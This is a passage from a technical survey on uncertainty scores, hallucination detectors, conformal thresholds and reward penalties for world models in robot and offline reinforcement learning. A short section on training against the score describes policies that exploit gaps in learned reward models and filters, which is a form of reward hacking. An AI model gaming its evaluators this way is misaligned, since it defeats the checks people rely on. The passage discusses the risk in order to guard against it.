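The second term doesn't depend on q, so the probe does best by outputting q = p. A loss with this property is a *strictly proper scoring rule*. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper and gave almost the same calibration in C3. The probe can use a fixed ε, sort errors into several ranges, or take ε as an input so that the user can choose it later.

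The team trained C3 on Bridge and DROID, two collections of recordings from real robot arms. To test calibration, they grouped predictions by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share that was accurate. On DROID, the average gap was 7.3 percentage points and the largest was 17.4. They also recorded 50 trajectories with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or attachments on the gripper. The average gap on these trajectories was 10 points.

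A well-calibrated probe can still rank samples poorly. If 70% of elements are accurate, a probe that always outputs 0.7 is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing samples. On Bridge, the correlation between C3's confidence and the error was −0.37 with a fixed ε and −0.17 with an adjustable one. On DROID it was −0.15. Higher confidence therefore went with lower error, but only weakly. In a separate comparison, the variance across seeds had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, against −0.36 for C3. C3's advantage there was that it used less compute, since it doesn't need several videos.

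The proof that q approaches p applies only to the distribution the probe was trained on. In the corridor, every training prediction is correct, so a probe could learn to report full confidence everywhere, including at the wall. The results on the 50 unfamiliar trajectories are encouraging, but those trajectories were unfamiliar mostly in how the scene looked. The researchers chose light attachments that didn't noticeably alter the robot's dynamics, so the test is weaker evidence about unfamiliar physics.

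*Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, by Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), builds the estimate into the prediction itself. It applies to models such as Dreamer that predict a probability for each of several discrete codes. The network's outputs are read as amounts of evidence, with a total S, and the *doubt* about a transition is

u = W / (W + S)

Here W is a constant set to 2. The doubt is 0.01 when S = 198 and 0.5 when S = 2. A sharp prediction can still have high doubt, because all the evidence can favour one outcome even when there is very little of it. During training, a penalty pulls the evidence towards zero, and only recorded transitions counteract that pull.

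The method needs no extra parameters or model runs, but it requires training the model this way. In one test it raised an alarm before each of a simulated agent's 20 falls, while the entropy of the predictions (how spread out they are) gave no warning of any of them. Wen and colleagues also multiply the trust in successive steps, so one doubtful step lowers the trust in everything after it. This addresses the problem Berger and colleagues found, where a rollout that has gone wrong drifts back to familiar codes and looks reliable again.

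### Finding the wrong part of a frame

A false prediction often affects only a small part of the image. *MEND*, by Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), uses a separate network to locate that part without labels. They tested it on DINO-WM, a world model that represents each frame as 196 codes, one per image patch.

To train the network, they took the true next state z′ from a recording, added Gaussian noise of size σ, and had the network predict the direction back. In this way it learns

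s(z̃ | z) = ∇ log q_σ(z̃ | z)

where z is the current state, z̃ the noisy next state and q_σ the slightly blurred distribution of real next states. The vector s points towards more plausible states. For small σ and a prediction at distance r from the nearest reachable state, its length is about r/σ². A long vector therefore signals a hallucination, and the part of the vector belonging to each patch shows where the problem is.

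Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish between next states that no action could produce and next states that only a different action could produce. MEND doesn't use the action, so it mainly detects the first kind. For example, if a model of the corridor predicted that a full step right from 4 ends at 3, MEND would accept the prediction because a step left leads from 4 to 3.

The test used two navigation tasks, and a prediction counted as a hallucination if its error was above the median. The comparison method fits a single Gaussian distribution to valid states.

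| Task | Detection AUROC, MEND | Detection AUROC, single Gaussian | Locating wrong patches (random = 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.874 |

In PointMaze, MEND was better at finding the wrong patches but worse at deciding whether the whole frame was wrong. The agent fills only a small part of that scene, so the errors are concentrated but have little effect on the whole frame. Adding the action as an input to the network didn't help, and an inverse-dynamics check scored 0.490 on Wall, no better than chance. The world model had also received the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually matched the action.

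Moving a prediction along s can also correct it. A single correction reduced the error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. This correction can't repair an error that leads to another plausible state, because that state doesn't look wrong. The network also learns from recorded transitions and was tested on held-out recordings of the same environments, so its performance far outside the data is still unknown.

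### Distance to the recordings

A *nearest-neighbour support score* measures how close a sample is to the nearest example in the data, without using the model's internal workings. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) applies it to short sequences, because steps that are each plausible can still add up to an implausible movement.

1. Cut the recordings into windows of eight transitions.
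2. Train an encoder that places nearby windows from the same recording close together and windows from different recordings further apart.
3. Encode the latest eight transitions of a rollout and find the ten nearest recorded windows.
4. Average the distances to them:

d(ŵ) = (1/K) Σ ‖ ẑ − z_j ‖, with K = 10

The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the scores that recorded windows get when each is compared with all the others. When a new transition's score exceeds the cut-off, the method discards that transition and stops the rollout. The study used an ensemble of seven networks as its world model, but the score would work with just one.

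The researchers kept only 100 of 1,000 recorded episodes for each of three simulated robots, so that generated data would be useful. The table shows the average normalised return over five training runs.

| Training data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes | 67.4 | 61.2 | 58.7 |
| With five-step rollouts | 84.6 | 79.8 | 75.2 |
| With rollouts stopped by ensemble disagreement | 86.4 | 81.7 | 77.8 |
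| With rollouts stopped by distance | 88.1 | 85.4 | 81.9 |
| 1,000 episodes | 93.2 | 91.5 | 88.7 |

On HalfCheetah, the distance score correlated at 0.94 with rollout error, compared with 0.31 for ensemble disagreement. This gap probably overstates its advantage. The researchers averaged over rollouts at each step, so the correlation mostly shows that both quantities grow with the number of steps. The distance would tend to grow anyway, because the first window contains seven recorded transitions and one generated one, and generated transitions gradually replace the recorded ones. A fair test would compare samples at the same step. The gains of 1.7 to 4.1 points in return over ensemble disagreement are a better guide to the practical benefit.

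In the corridor, the distance to the nearest recorded position rises towards the wall, from 1 at position 6 to 2 at position 7, even though the model is perfectly stable there. But like ensemble disagreement, the distance is as high for a step left from 7 as for a step towards the wall, although the model predicts the step left correctly.

The result also depends on how distance is measured. Kim and Sreenath used low-dimensional physical states. In Hansen and Wang's tests on images, nearest-neighbour distance did worse than all three corrected signals, particularly for diverging rollouts. Distances between image codes may reflect background and lighting more than the detail that matters. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) explores a related measure of coverage for robot policies, using a single trained policy's internal representation.

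### Checking the finished video

When a commercial model provides only the video, a user can still check whether the images are consistent with each other. Oh and Yun (2026), in *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, combined two such measures. One reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and measures how badly successive frames fit it. The other tracks how pixels move between frames. After putting both on a common scale, they added them with weights of about two thirds and one third:

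S = w₃ ŝ₃ + w_p ŝ_p

In one study, GPT-4o judged whether the robot succeeded in 30 generated videos for each of five tasks, to estimate the policy's success rate on the real robot. The actual rate was 79.0%. Randomly selected videos gave an estimate of 66.2%, and the ten most consistent videos per task gave 74.6%.

The improvement is less impressive for individual tasks, where the random estimates were off by 20 points on average and the filtered ones by 18. Errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in the overall figure. The ten *least* consistent videos also gave a better overall estimate (70.2%) than the random ones.

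Oh and Yun point out that a robot that never touches the object gets a misleadingly good score, since nothing in the video is distorted. On some other footage, when they replaced a frame with a corrupted one, the tracking sometimes failed completely and returned an error of zero.

Image quality is an even weaker guide. *HaWMPO* (2026) presents a trained hallucination detector and tests it on 50 short robot videos that people had labelled, 18 of them as hallucinations. A standard image-quality score did substantially worse than measures that compared the videos with the real outcome. After training, the detector doesn't need the real outcome, so it can score rollouts as the model generates them.

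### Choosing a signal

| Signal | What it needs | Extra cost per sample | Best at detecting | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding residual | Encoder and decoder | One decoding and one encoding | Images unlike the training data | A familiar but wrong scene |
| Denoising instability | Access to the denoising steps | Almost none | Unclear predictions, ignored actions | Stable errors |
| Seed variance | Ability to set the seed | Several generations | Diverging futures in nearly deterministic settings | Errors that every seed repeats; also flags real randomness |
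| Trained confidence | Recordings with true outcomes, internal features | One small network | Error types seen in training | New kinds of error |
| Evidence-based doubt | A model trained this way, with discrete codes | None | Unfamiliar pairs of state and action | Errors where evidence is wrongly high |
| MEND | Recorded transitions, patch codes | About half a model prediction | Unreachable states and where they are wrong | Plausible results of the wrong action |
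| Distance to the data | The recordings and a good encoder | A search through the recordings | Movements far from the data | Errors close to the data; also flags correct extrapolation |
| Video consistency | Only the video | Two vision models | Objects or scenes that deform | Smooth video of the wrong outcome |

Denoising instability is a sensible first choice when a model's internals are accessible, because the model already computes the necessary estimates. A distance score is a useful addition, since a prediction can be stable even where there are no training data. A second signal from the same denoising process adds less, because the two are likely to fail together. If the action matters, as it does for training a policy, it is also worth checking that changing the action changes the predicted future. A model whose predictions don't depend on the action can generate stable, familiar and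 consistent video that is useless for choosing between actions.

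## Testing whether a score can be trusted

A score should be trusted only after it has been compared with true prediction errors on the kinds of states and actions where the policy will use it. Held-out recordings are not enough, because a new policy soon reaches states and actions they don't cover. The test result can also become outdated, because further training changes which samples the policy encounters.

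### The procedure

1. Set aside whole trajectories before training the model. Neighbouring steps of a trajectory are nearly identical, so holding out single steps would leave near-copies of the test data in the training data.
2. Test predictions at the rollout length that policy training will use.
3. Include states and actions that the new policy will visit. Run the policy in the model, replay its actions in a simulator or on the real system, and record what happens. If neither is possible, recordings of a different policy are a rough substitute.
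4. Measure how well the score orders the samples by error (ranking) and whether it gives the right size of error (calibration).
5. Repeat the measurements for quantities that cost nothing, such as the step number, and check that the score does better.

Twenty trajectories of 400 steps give 8,000 predictions but only 20 independent tests. The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole trajectories.

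### Ranking, calibration and rare errors

The table shows five generated samples from the corridor illustration, with the spread of the three ensemble members' predictions and the true error.

| Position | Move | Spread | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | +1 | 0.060 | 0.2 |
| 6.4 | +1 | 0.064 | 0.4 |
| 6.6 | +1 | 0.067 | 0.6 |
| 6.8 | −1 | 0.070 | 0 |
| 7 | +1 | 0.073 | 1 |

The *Spearman correlation* compares two orderings. Number the n samples from 1 to n by spread and again by error, and let d be the difference between a sample's two numbers. Without ties,

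ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The step left from 6.8 ranks fourth by spread but first by error, so its d is 3. The three samples above it in the table each have a d of −1, and the last has a d of 0. The squares sum to 12, which gives ρ = 1 − 72/120 = 0.4. Without that sample, the step left from 6.8, ρ would be 1.

Computing the *AUROC* requires defining a bad sample, for example as one with an error above 0.5. Two samples are then bad and three are good, which makes six pairs of one bad and one good sample. The bad sample has the larger spread in five of these pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

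*Coverage*, the share of errors that fall within the predicted range, measures calibration. Here only one in five errors falls within one standard deviation, compared with an expected 68%. Multiplying every predicted standard deviation by ten raises coverage to four in five but leaves ρ and the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. Ranking alone is enough for a filter that keeps the best fifth of the samples. A penalty subtracted from the reward also depends on the size of the score, which can be far off even when the ranking is good, as Singh found for RWM-U.

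When bad samples are rare, a filter with a high AUROC can still flag mostly good ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples are bad, and a filter flags 9 of them along with a tenth of the good ones. Of the 108 samples it flags, only about 8% are bad; this share is the filter's *precision*. Losing 99 good samples may not matter if they are easy to replace, but it does if they are the only ones that show something new.

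### Comparing with the step number

Errors and most scores grow during a rollout, so a score may rank samples well only because it rises with the step number. In the four-step corridor rollout described earlier, the ensemble's spread put the samples in exactly the same order as the step number, so by this test the ensemble ranks them no better than counting steps would.

One way to remove the effect of time is to compare only samples from the same step. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, show how much difference this can make. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal runs of a simulated lunar lander, then tested them on 20 runs for each of nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, a stuck engine or altered physics. Each fault began at step 166 of a 500-step run.

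The detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the comparison ignored the step number. But on runs with no fault, it also separated late steps from early ones with an AUROC of 0.812. When Mittag and colleagues compared each faulty run with a normal run at the same steps, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, close to chance.

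| Detector | AUROC, same steps | Average delay before an alarm (maximum 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of an ensemble (PEDM) | 0.874 | 272 |
| Statistics of a moving time window | 0.839 | 49 |
| Density of the recordings | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 130 |
| Distance from the average, scaled by covariance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 262 |
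| Accumulated deviation | 0.495 | 146 |

PEDM ranked best but raised alarms later than the other detectors, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out normal data. Faulty steps usually scored higher than normal ones but stayed below that threshold. No detector was best for every fault. The hardest fault to detect was a change in physics that applied only when the main engine fired, where the best AUROC was 0.636.

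These detectors monitor a real run, so PEDM can compare its prediction with the state that actually follows. A generated sample has no such state, so only the other three of the top four detectors could score one. The test also covers just one environment and one policy. Its method of comparing equal steps is therefore safer to apply to generated samples than its ranking of detectors.

### An early test on exploiting policies

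*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presented the first controlled comparison of uncertainty scores for offline learning. The comparison used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and two kinds of test data.

In the first test, the researchers trained models on one D4RL dataset and evaluated them on recordings of other policies. In the second, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and chose the five whose returns the model overestimated most. They generated rollouts with these policies, then loaded each imagined state and action into the simulator to find the true next state. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each score and the model's squared error.

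| Score | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest difference between two members | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Disagreement about a sample's likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
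| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The total ensemble standard deviation was best or tied for best in every column. The last two scores compare whole probability distributions, which seems to make them sensitive to small errors in the predicted variances.

For the three best scores, the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was always lower than the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings. On Hopper's other recordings, for example, the largest predicted variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 and a Spearman correlation of 0.71. Using more models in the ensemble could improve one correlation while worsening the other.

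The difference affected the trained policies. Squaring a standard deviation gives a variance, which orders samples almost identically but exaggerates large values, and multiplying the penalty by a constant can't correct for this. When the researchers searched for the best settings, penalties based on the variance never worked well on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah they worked much better than penalties based on the standard deviation.

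Errors often came in spikes, and a rollout could return to valid states afterwards. The ensemble standard deviation detected the worst 1% of errors with an AUROC of 0.93 but an *average precision* (precision averaged over cut-offs) of only 0.25. A random score would have an average precision of about 0.01, so the detector was useful, but it produced many false positives.

The scores also detected large errors better than they detected samples far from the data. For the top 10%, the AUROC was 0.90 for errors and 0.79 for distance. This helps when the aim is to keep correct samples that lie outside the data.

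### Models that encode the state but mispredict actions

The error in that comparison covered the whole predicted state. A policy needs something more specific, namely how the outcome changes when the action changes. Vakalis (August 2026) tested this directly, with a sequence of three checks:

1. Can a simple linear readout recover the relevant quantity, such as the robot's speed, from the model's code for a real image?
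2. When the action changes in the real environment, can the same readout detect the effect in the codes of the real outcomes?
3. When the model predicts the outcomes itself, does its predicted effect match the real one?

The third result counts only if the first two checks pass, because otherwise the error could come from the readout instead of the model's prediction. The comparison includes a prediction of no effect and a readout from the real outcome as reference points.

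All the models in the next table passed the first two checks. The tasks are simulated, and the effects are measured after five steps. An R² of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a negative R² here means a prediction worse than assuming the action has no effect.

| Task and model family | R² of effects read from real outcomes | R² of effects predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 models) | 0.127 to 0.198 | −6.33 to −3.36 |
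| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 models) | about 0.390 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 models) | 0.733 to 0.789 | −0.869, 0.287 and 0.367 |

On Cheetah, the LeWorldModel codes contained the current speed (R² of 0.579 to 0.609), but the predicted effects on speed were worse than no prediction. The part of the predicted change in the code that carried speed pointed in an almost unrelated direction and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. An ordinary comparison of codes would probably have missed this fault, because the predicted change as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction (cosine of 0.85 to 0.89).

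PreJEPA failed more mildly, by predicting almost no effect. On Finger Spin, one of the three models did worse than assuming no effect. In all eleven cases, a readout from the model's predicted outcome was less accurate than one from the real outcome. The Cheetah result for LeWorldModel is the least reliable because the readout measured these effects poorly even from real outcomes, with an R² below 0.2.

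Accurate reward predictions don't guarantee accurate predictions of effects either. Vakalis compared five published sizes of another model, TD-MPC2, with a coarser test of how well each predicted the physical state. Larger state errors went with lower returns (rank correlation −0.90), while reward error stayed between 0.03 and 0.09. The largest model had nearly the best reward predictions but the worst state predictions, and its return collapsed. Five related models on one task can't establish a general rule, but these results are a reason to test predicted states separately.

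### A score that did not transfer

Vakalis then tested ensemble disagreement as a score for the five PreJEPA models. (The study's Dreamer experiments examined where that model stores information and did not test this score.) With actions from a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a Spearman correlation of 0.678 with the error. With random actions, the correlation was 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080). Testing the score only with the trained policy would not have revealed this drop.

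*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) found a similar pattern in imitation learning. In the region covered by expert recordings, held-out error generally rose with disagreement. Outside that region, the relationship was weaker, and higher disagreement didn't always mean higher error.

One remedy is to add a term for distance from the training data. Vakalis weighted the disagreement percentile and a support score equally, which improved the overall ranking within PreJEPA by 0.024. Vakalis then tested the same formula on two other model families in turn.

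| Score | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and support | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Support alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

Adding the support term made the ranking worse in both families. The losses are small, but their 95% intervals exclude zero, and the combined score also did worse in each of the three LeWorldModel runs. A correction developed on one kind of model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another. Distance to recorded windows worked better than disagreement when Kim and Sreenath used it to stop rollouts, so the result is evidence against this formula more than against distance scores in general.

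The study covers two tasks, measures one quantity in each, and uses predictions only five steps long. Vakalis looked at 32 systems from 13 families, and only PreJEPA met every original criterion for inclusion. All tests of the support term used one task. No experiment tested whether choosing models or samples by these measures leads to better policies.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A score becomes a filter once it has a threshold. *Conformal prediction* sets one from held-out data and limits how often it rejects ordinary trajectories:

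1. Hold out n trajectories that the model did not train on.
2. Reduce each trajectory to one number, such as its highest score.
3. Sort the numbers and use the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. Flag a new trajectory if its number is above q.

If no two numbers are equal, the guarantee is

1 − α ≤ Pr(new number ≤ q) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

With 19 trajectories and α = 0.1, k is 18. The new trajectory's number is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, and it is at or below the threshold in 18 of them. So 90% of such trajectories pass, whatever the distribution of scores.

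This argument assumes that the trajectories are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Trajectories drawn independently from one fixed source meet this condition. The procedure uses one number per trajectory because successive steps within a trajectory aren't exchangeable, since each depends on the last.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not how many bad samples pass. In the corridor illustration, the reverse check gives every recorded step a deviation of 0, so the threshold is 0. All ordinary trajectories pass, as guaranteed, but the false step through the wall also passes.

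Even so, a calibrated threshold can be much better than a guess. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) used a conformal threshold to limit the ensemble disagreement of a world model for a simulated car. The training data included no driving in the unsafe area. With this threshold, the system correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. When the team loosened the threshold by 0.3, it correctly classified only 43% of unsafe states.

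### A monitor for a cable-handling robot

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied a conformal threshold to a two-armed robot that a technician controlled remotely to plug in cables in a data centre. Their world model has fewer than 600,000 trainable parameters and works on codes from the Cosmos Tokenizer, NVIDIA's pretrained video encoder. The world model learned only from runs without failures.

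The score is the average standard deviation that the model predicts for the next code. Ward and colleagues smoothed it over 50 steps and took the maximum for each trajectory. They had 83 normal trajectories for training and validation, 7 for setting the threshold, and 7 for testing, along with 9 failures. With a target of 85%, the monitor passed 87.9% of normal trajectories and flagged 95.1% of failures, averaged over 32 random splits of the normal data. The weighted accuracy was 92.0%.

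With seven trajectories, the formula above uses the largest of the seven numbers, which gives an expected pass rate of 7/8, or 87.5%. The average result was close to this, but results for normal trajectories had a standard deviation of 17 points across splits. A conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so one small set can give a threshold that is much too strict or too loose.

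Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their data violate exchangeability because conditions, operators and hardware change over time. In one example, the uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable, which is what a monitor should detect. It also rose during grasps that the operator abandoned without a failure. The uncertainty returned to normal once the dropped cable was out of view, but using the trajectory's maximum uncertainty preserves the warning.

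### Calibrating one quantity and thresholding another

The guarantee applies only to the number that was calibrated, which can easily differ from the number a method uses. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) illustrates this with an offline method that has no world model. The method trains several value networks and makes its value estimates more conservative at states where the networks disagree.

UNIQ holds out 20% of the transitions and calculates how far each one is from satisfying the Bellman update:

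residual = | r + γ V(s′) − V(s) |

The conformal threshold q is a high quantile of these residuals. UNIQ divides the disagreement σ between its value networks by q to get u, and treats u above 1 as a sign of poor coverage. But q only limits how often a new residual is large, and σ can be large more often than that. If 90% of residuals were below 1 and σ were 2 everywhere, u would exceed 1 at every state.

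Upadhyay describes the division as a global rescaling that gives no guarantee for individual states. In an appendix, Upadhyay claims a limit on how often u exceeds 1 in familiar states, but supports it only by arguing that residuals and disagreement tend to be large in the same places. Dividing by one number also leaves the ranking of states unchanged.

The rescaling may still be useful. UNIQ averaged 85.2 on nine D4RL datasets, compared with 81.6 for IQL, the method it extends. On the mixed Hopper recordings, removing the calibration lowered the score from 59.3 to 16.1. However, both Hopper scores come from single runs, and in the main comparison the full method averaged 101.6 over three runs on the same recordings, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Because the value networks change during training, UNIQ has to recalculate q periodically, and the coverage holds only at the moment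 of calibration.

### When the policy changes the data

Exchangeability fails when a new policy produces the trajectories. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with what happens when the car accelerates, because pedestrians react to the car. Every policy update causes the same problem. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) likewise treats each threshold as valid only for the policy that produced its calibration data.

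In the corridor, the largest disagreement on recorded positions is 0.041, so no threshold calibrated there can be higher. A policy that always steps right from position 5 reaches position 6, where the disagreement is 0.057. All of its trajectories therefore trigger an alarm, rather than the 10% that calibration was supposed to give. If the score stayed low while errors grew, as Berger and colleagues observed in Dreamer, the bad trajectories would pass without an alarm.

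One correction is to reweight the calibration data. Each recorded action counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy takes it:

weight = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes how researchers extended this method from a fixed shift to one round of policy change, and then to many. If the old policy stepped right 10% of the time and the new one does so 50%, each recorded step right counts five times. Over four such steps, the weights multiply to 625, so a few trajectories can determine the result. If the old policy never reached a state, as at the corridor's wall, there is no data to reweight.

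Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead recalibrate on new trajectories after each update and add a margin that grows with the size of the next policy change. Their method requires a known limit on how strongly the surroundings can react, and permission to run each new policy.

### Training against the score

A policy trained on filtered samples also learns from the bad samples the filter misses. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 plans, of which 20 are bad but have higher predicted returns than the other 980. A filter passes every good plan and catches each bad one with a probability of 95%. On average, about one in a thousand of the plans that pass is bad. But if the misses are independent, the chance that at least one bad plan passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. When that happens, an algorithm that picks the plan with the highest predicted return will choose a bad one.

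*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the same risk for language models trained with a learned reward model, where the policy can move towards regions where the reward model is unreliable. The 2021 comparison gives some evidence for world models. On HalfCheetah but not Hopper, the best score ranked errors less well on rollouts from policies that had exploited the model than on other recordings. Those policies were trained without a penalty, so their training didn't reward finding samples with misleadingly low scores. Training against the score could lower the correlation further, but the experiment didn't test this.

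The test therefore has to be repeated after training, with the final policy's rollouts. Replaying a random selection of the samples that passed shows how many bad ones the filter misses. The passing samples with the highest predicted returns are also worth replaying, because they influence the policy most.

Choosing between several trained policies creates the problem again. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that picking the most aggressive policy that still looks safe favours policies whose risk the test has underestimated. An ordinary conformal guarantee no longer holds after such a choice. The paper's method starts from a policy known to be safe and allows larger changes only while every policy checked so far stays within the risk limit. A simpler precaution is to reserve one set of real trials and use it only to test the policy after it has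 been chosen.

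## Acting on the score: penalise, stop, discard or collect data

Once a generated sample has a score, the training procedure can subtract the score from the reward, end the rollout, discard the sample, or send the agent to collect real data at that point. Wen and colleagues list methods that use ensemble disagreement to halt, weight, mask or truncate rollouts, and one that instead rewards the agent for seeking disagreement.

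### Subtracting the score from the reward

The best-known penalty method comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. It takes the branched-rollout algorithm of Janner and colleagues and replaces each generated reward with

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u is the uncertainty score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A policy can still take a highly uncertain step if the expected reward outweighs the penalty.

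The argument for this formula starts from the gap between predicted and real returns. Let G(s, a) be the true value of the predicted next state minus the true value of the real next state. Suppose a policy runs for j steps in the model and continues in reality from there. Making the switch one step later changes the expected return by γ^(j+1) times the average of G at that step. The sum of these changes is the whole gap:

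η̂(π) − η(π) = γ · E[ Σ γ^t G(s_t, a_t) ]

Here η̂ is the predicted return, η is the real return, and the average is over rollouts in the model. If λu is at least γ|G| everywhere, the penalised return can't exceed the real one, so training maximises a lower bound on real performance.

Nobody can compute G, because it depends on the true value of each state. Yu and colleagues therefore use an upper limit. If no reward is larger than r_max, |G| is at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. The guarantee then needs λ = γ r_max/(1 − γ) and a score u that is never smaller than this distance. Under those conditions, the trained policy π̂ satisfies

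η(π̂) ≥ max over π of [ η(π) − 2λ ε_u(π) ]

where ε_u(π) is the discounted total of u along the rollouts of π. The policy that made the recordings should have a small ε_u, so the new policy should do at least about as well.

The argument depends on u exceeding the true error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their practical score, the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts, is not guaranteed to do so. They let the user choose λ, larger if u understates the error and smaller if u overstates it.

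### Choosing the penalty in the corridor

In the corridor illustration, the three ensemble members have a spread of about 0.0163 times the distance from position 2.5. Going right from 5, the agent takes steps from positions 5, 6, 7 and 8. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalties add up to

λ (0.041 + 0.9 × 0.057 + 0.81 × 0.073 + 0.729 × 0.090) ≈ 0.217λ

Going left, it takes steps from 5, 4 and 3, and the penalties come to about 0.069λ.

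| λ | Penalised return, right | Penalised return, left | Plan chosen | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729 | 0.405 | right | 0 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.336 | right | 0 |
| 2 | 0.294 | 0.266 | right | 0 |
| 3 | 0.077 | 0.197 | left | 0.405 |

The agent's choice changes at λ ≈ 2.2. Below that, the penalty lowers the predicted return without changing what the agent does. The lower bound is also wrong at λ = 1, where it is 0.512 for going right although the real return is 0. At λ = 3 the policy is correct, even though the bound for going right is still wrong.

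The recordings can't show that λ should be above 2.2, because they would be the same if someone removed the wall. The models and every penalty in the table would also stay the same, but going right would then really earn 0.729, and λ = 3 would make the agent earn 0.324 less.

Other ways of tuning λ offline don't help either. Choosing the λ with the highest predicted return always selects zero. Testing on held-back recordings measures the model's accuracy, which doesn't depend on λ. A single real attempt at going right would resolve this, but the attempt is harmless only if the obstacle is a wall and not a staircase. Where mistakes could do harm, it is safer to start with a large λ and lower it between supervised trials.

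### What the penalty achieved

Yu and colleagues tested the penalty by removing or replacing it. In two of their tasks, the recordings showed a robot running forward, but the new reward was for jumping in one task and for running at a 30° angle in the other. The table gives average returns.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed recordings | Walker2d, mixed recordings | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, running at 30° |
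|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | not tested | 3,819 | not tested |

The penalty made the most difference in the two tasks that required going beyond the training data. On HalfCheetah's mixed recordings, it didn't raise the average, though results varied less between runs. Penalising the true error, which requires the simulator, improved one result by 9% and slightly lowered the average on the other, so a perfect score would have added little in these tasks.

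The method did worse as the task moved further from the recordings. When the Ant had to run at 60°, the policy scored 841, about the same as the average of the recordings (847). At 90° it scored −503. A penalty can keep a policy from relying on bad predictions, but it doesn't make the model more accurate on tasks far from its data.

Yu and colleagues mostly chose λ and the rollout length from the values 1 and 5, picking the pair that gave the best final policy in the simulator. This required trials in the test environment, even though the policies themselves learned from fixed recordings. The practice is still common, so benchmark scores for offline methods usually overstate what someone who can't run such trials could achieve.

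### Ending the rollout in a bad state

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) took a stricter approach at about the same time. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known only if the model's error there is guaranteed to be at most α, so some pairs that the model predicts accurately count as unknown. An unknown pair leads to an artificial state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

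HALT needs a low reward because simply ending the rollout can make an unknown region attractive. For example, if each ordinary step has a reward of −1, ending the rollout with zero reward avoids further losses.

Kidambi and colleagues train four models and call a pair unknown if the largest difference between any two of their predictions exceeds a threshold. In the corridor, the largest difference among the three models is 0.10 at position 5, 0.14 at 6, 0.18 at 7 and 0.22 at 8. Any threshold from 0.10 to just below 0.22 sends the agent to HALT before it can collect the false reward, so the policy goes left, whatever the size of κ. The largest disagreement on the recordings is also 0.10, which makes it a natural starting value for the threshold. But the same threshold would block the better route if the corridor had no wall.

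The theory limits how far the value in this cautious model can exceed the real value. Leaving aside errors in the starting state, the limit is

2γ r_max α / (1 − γ)²

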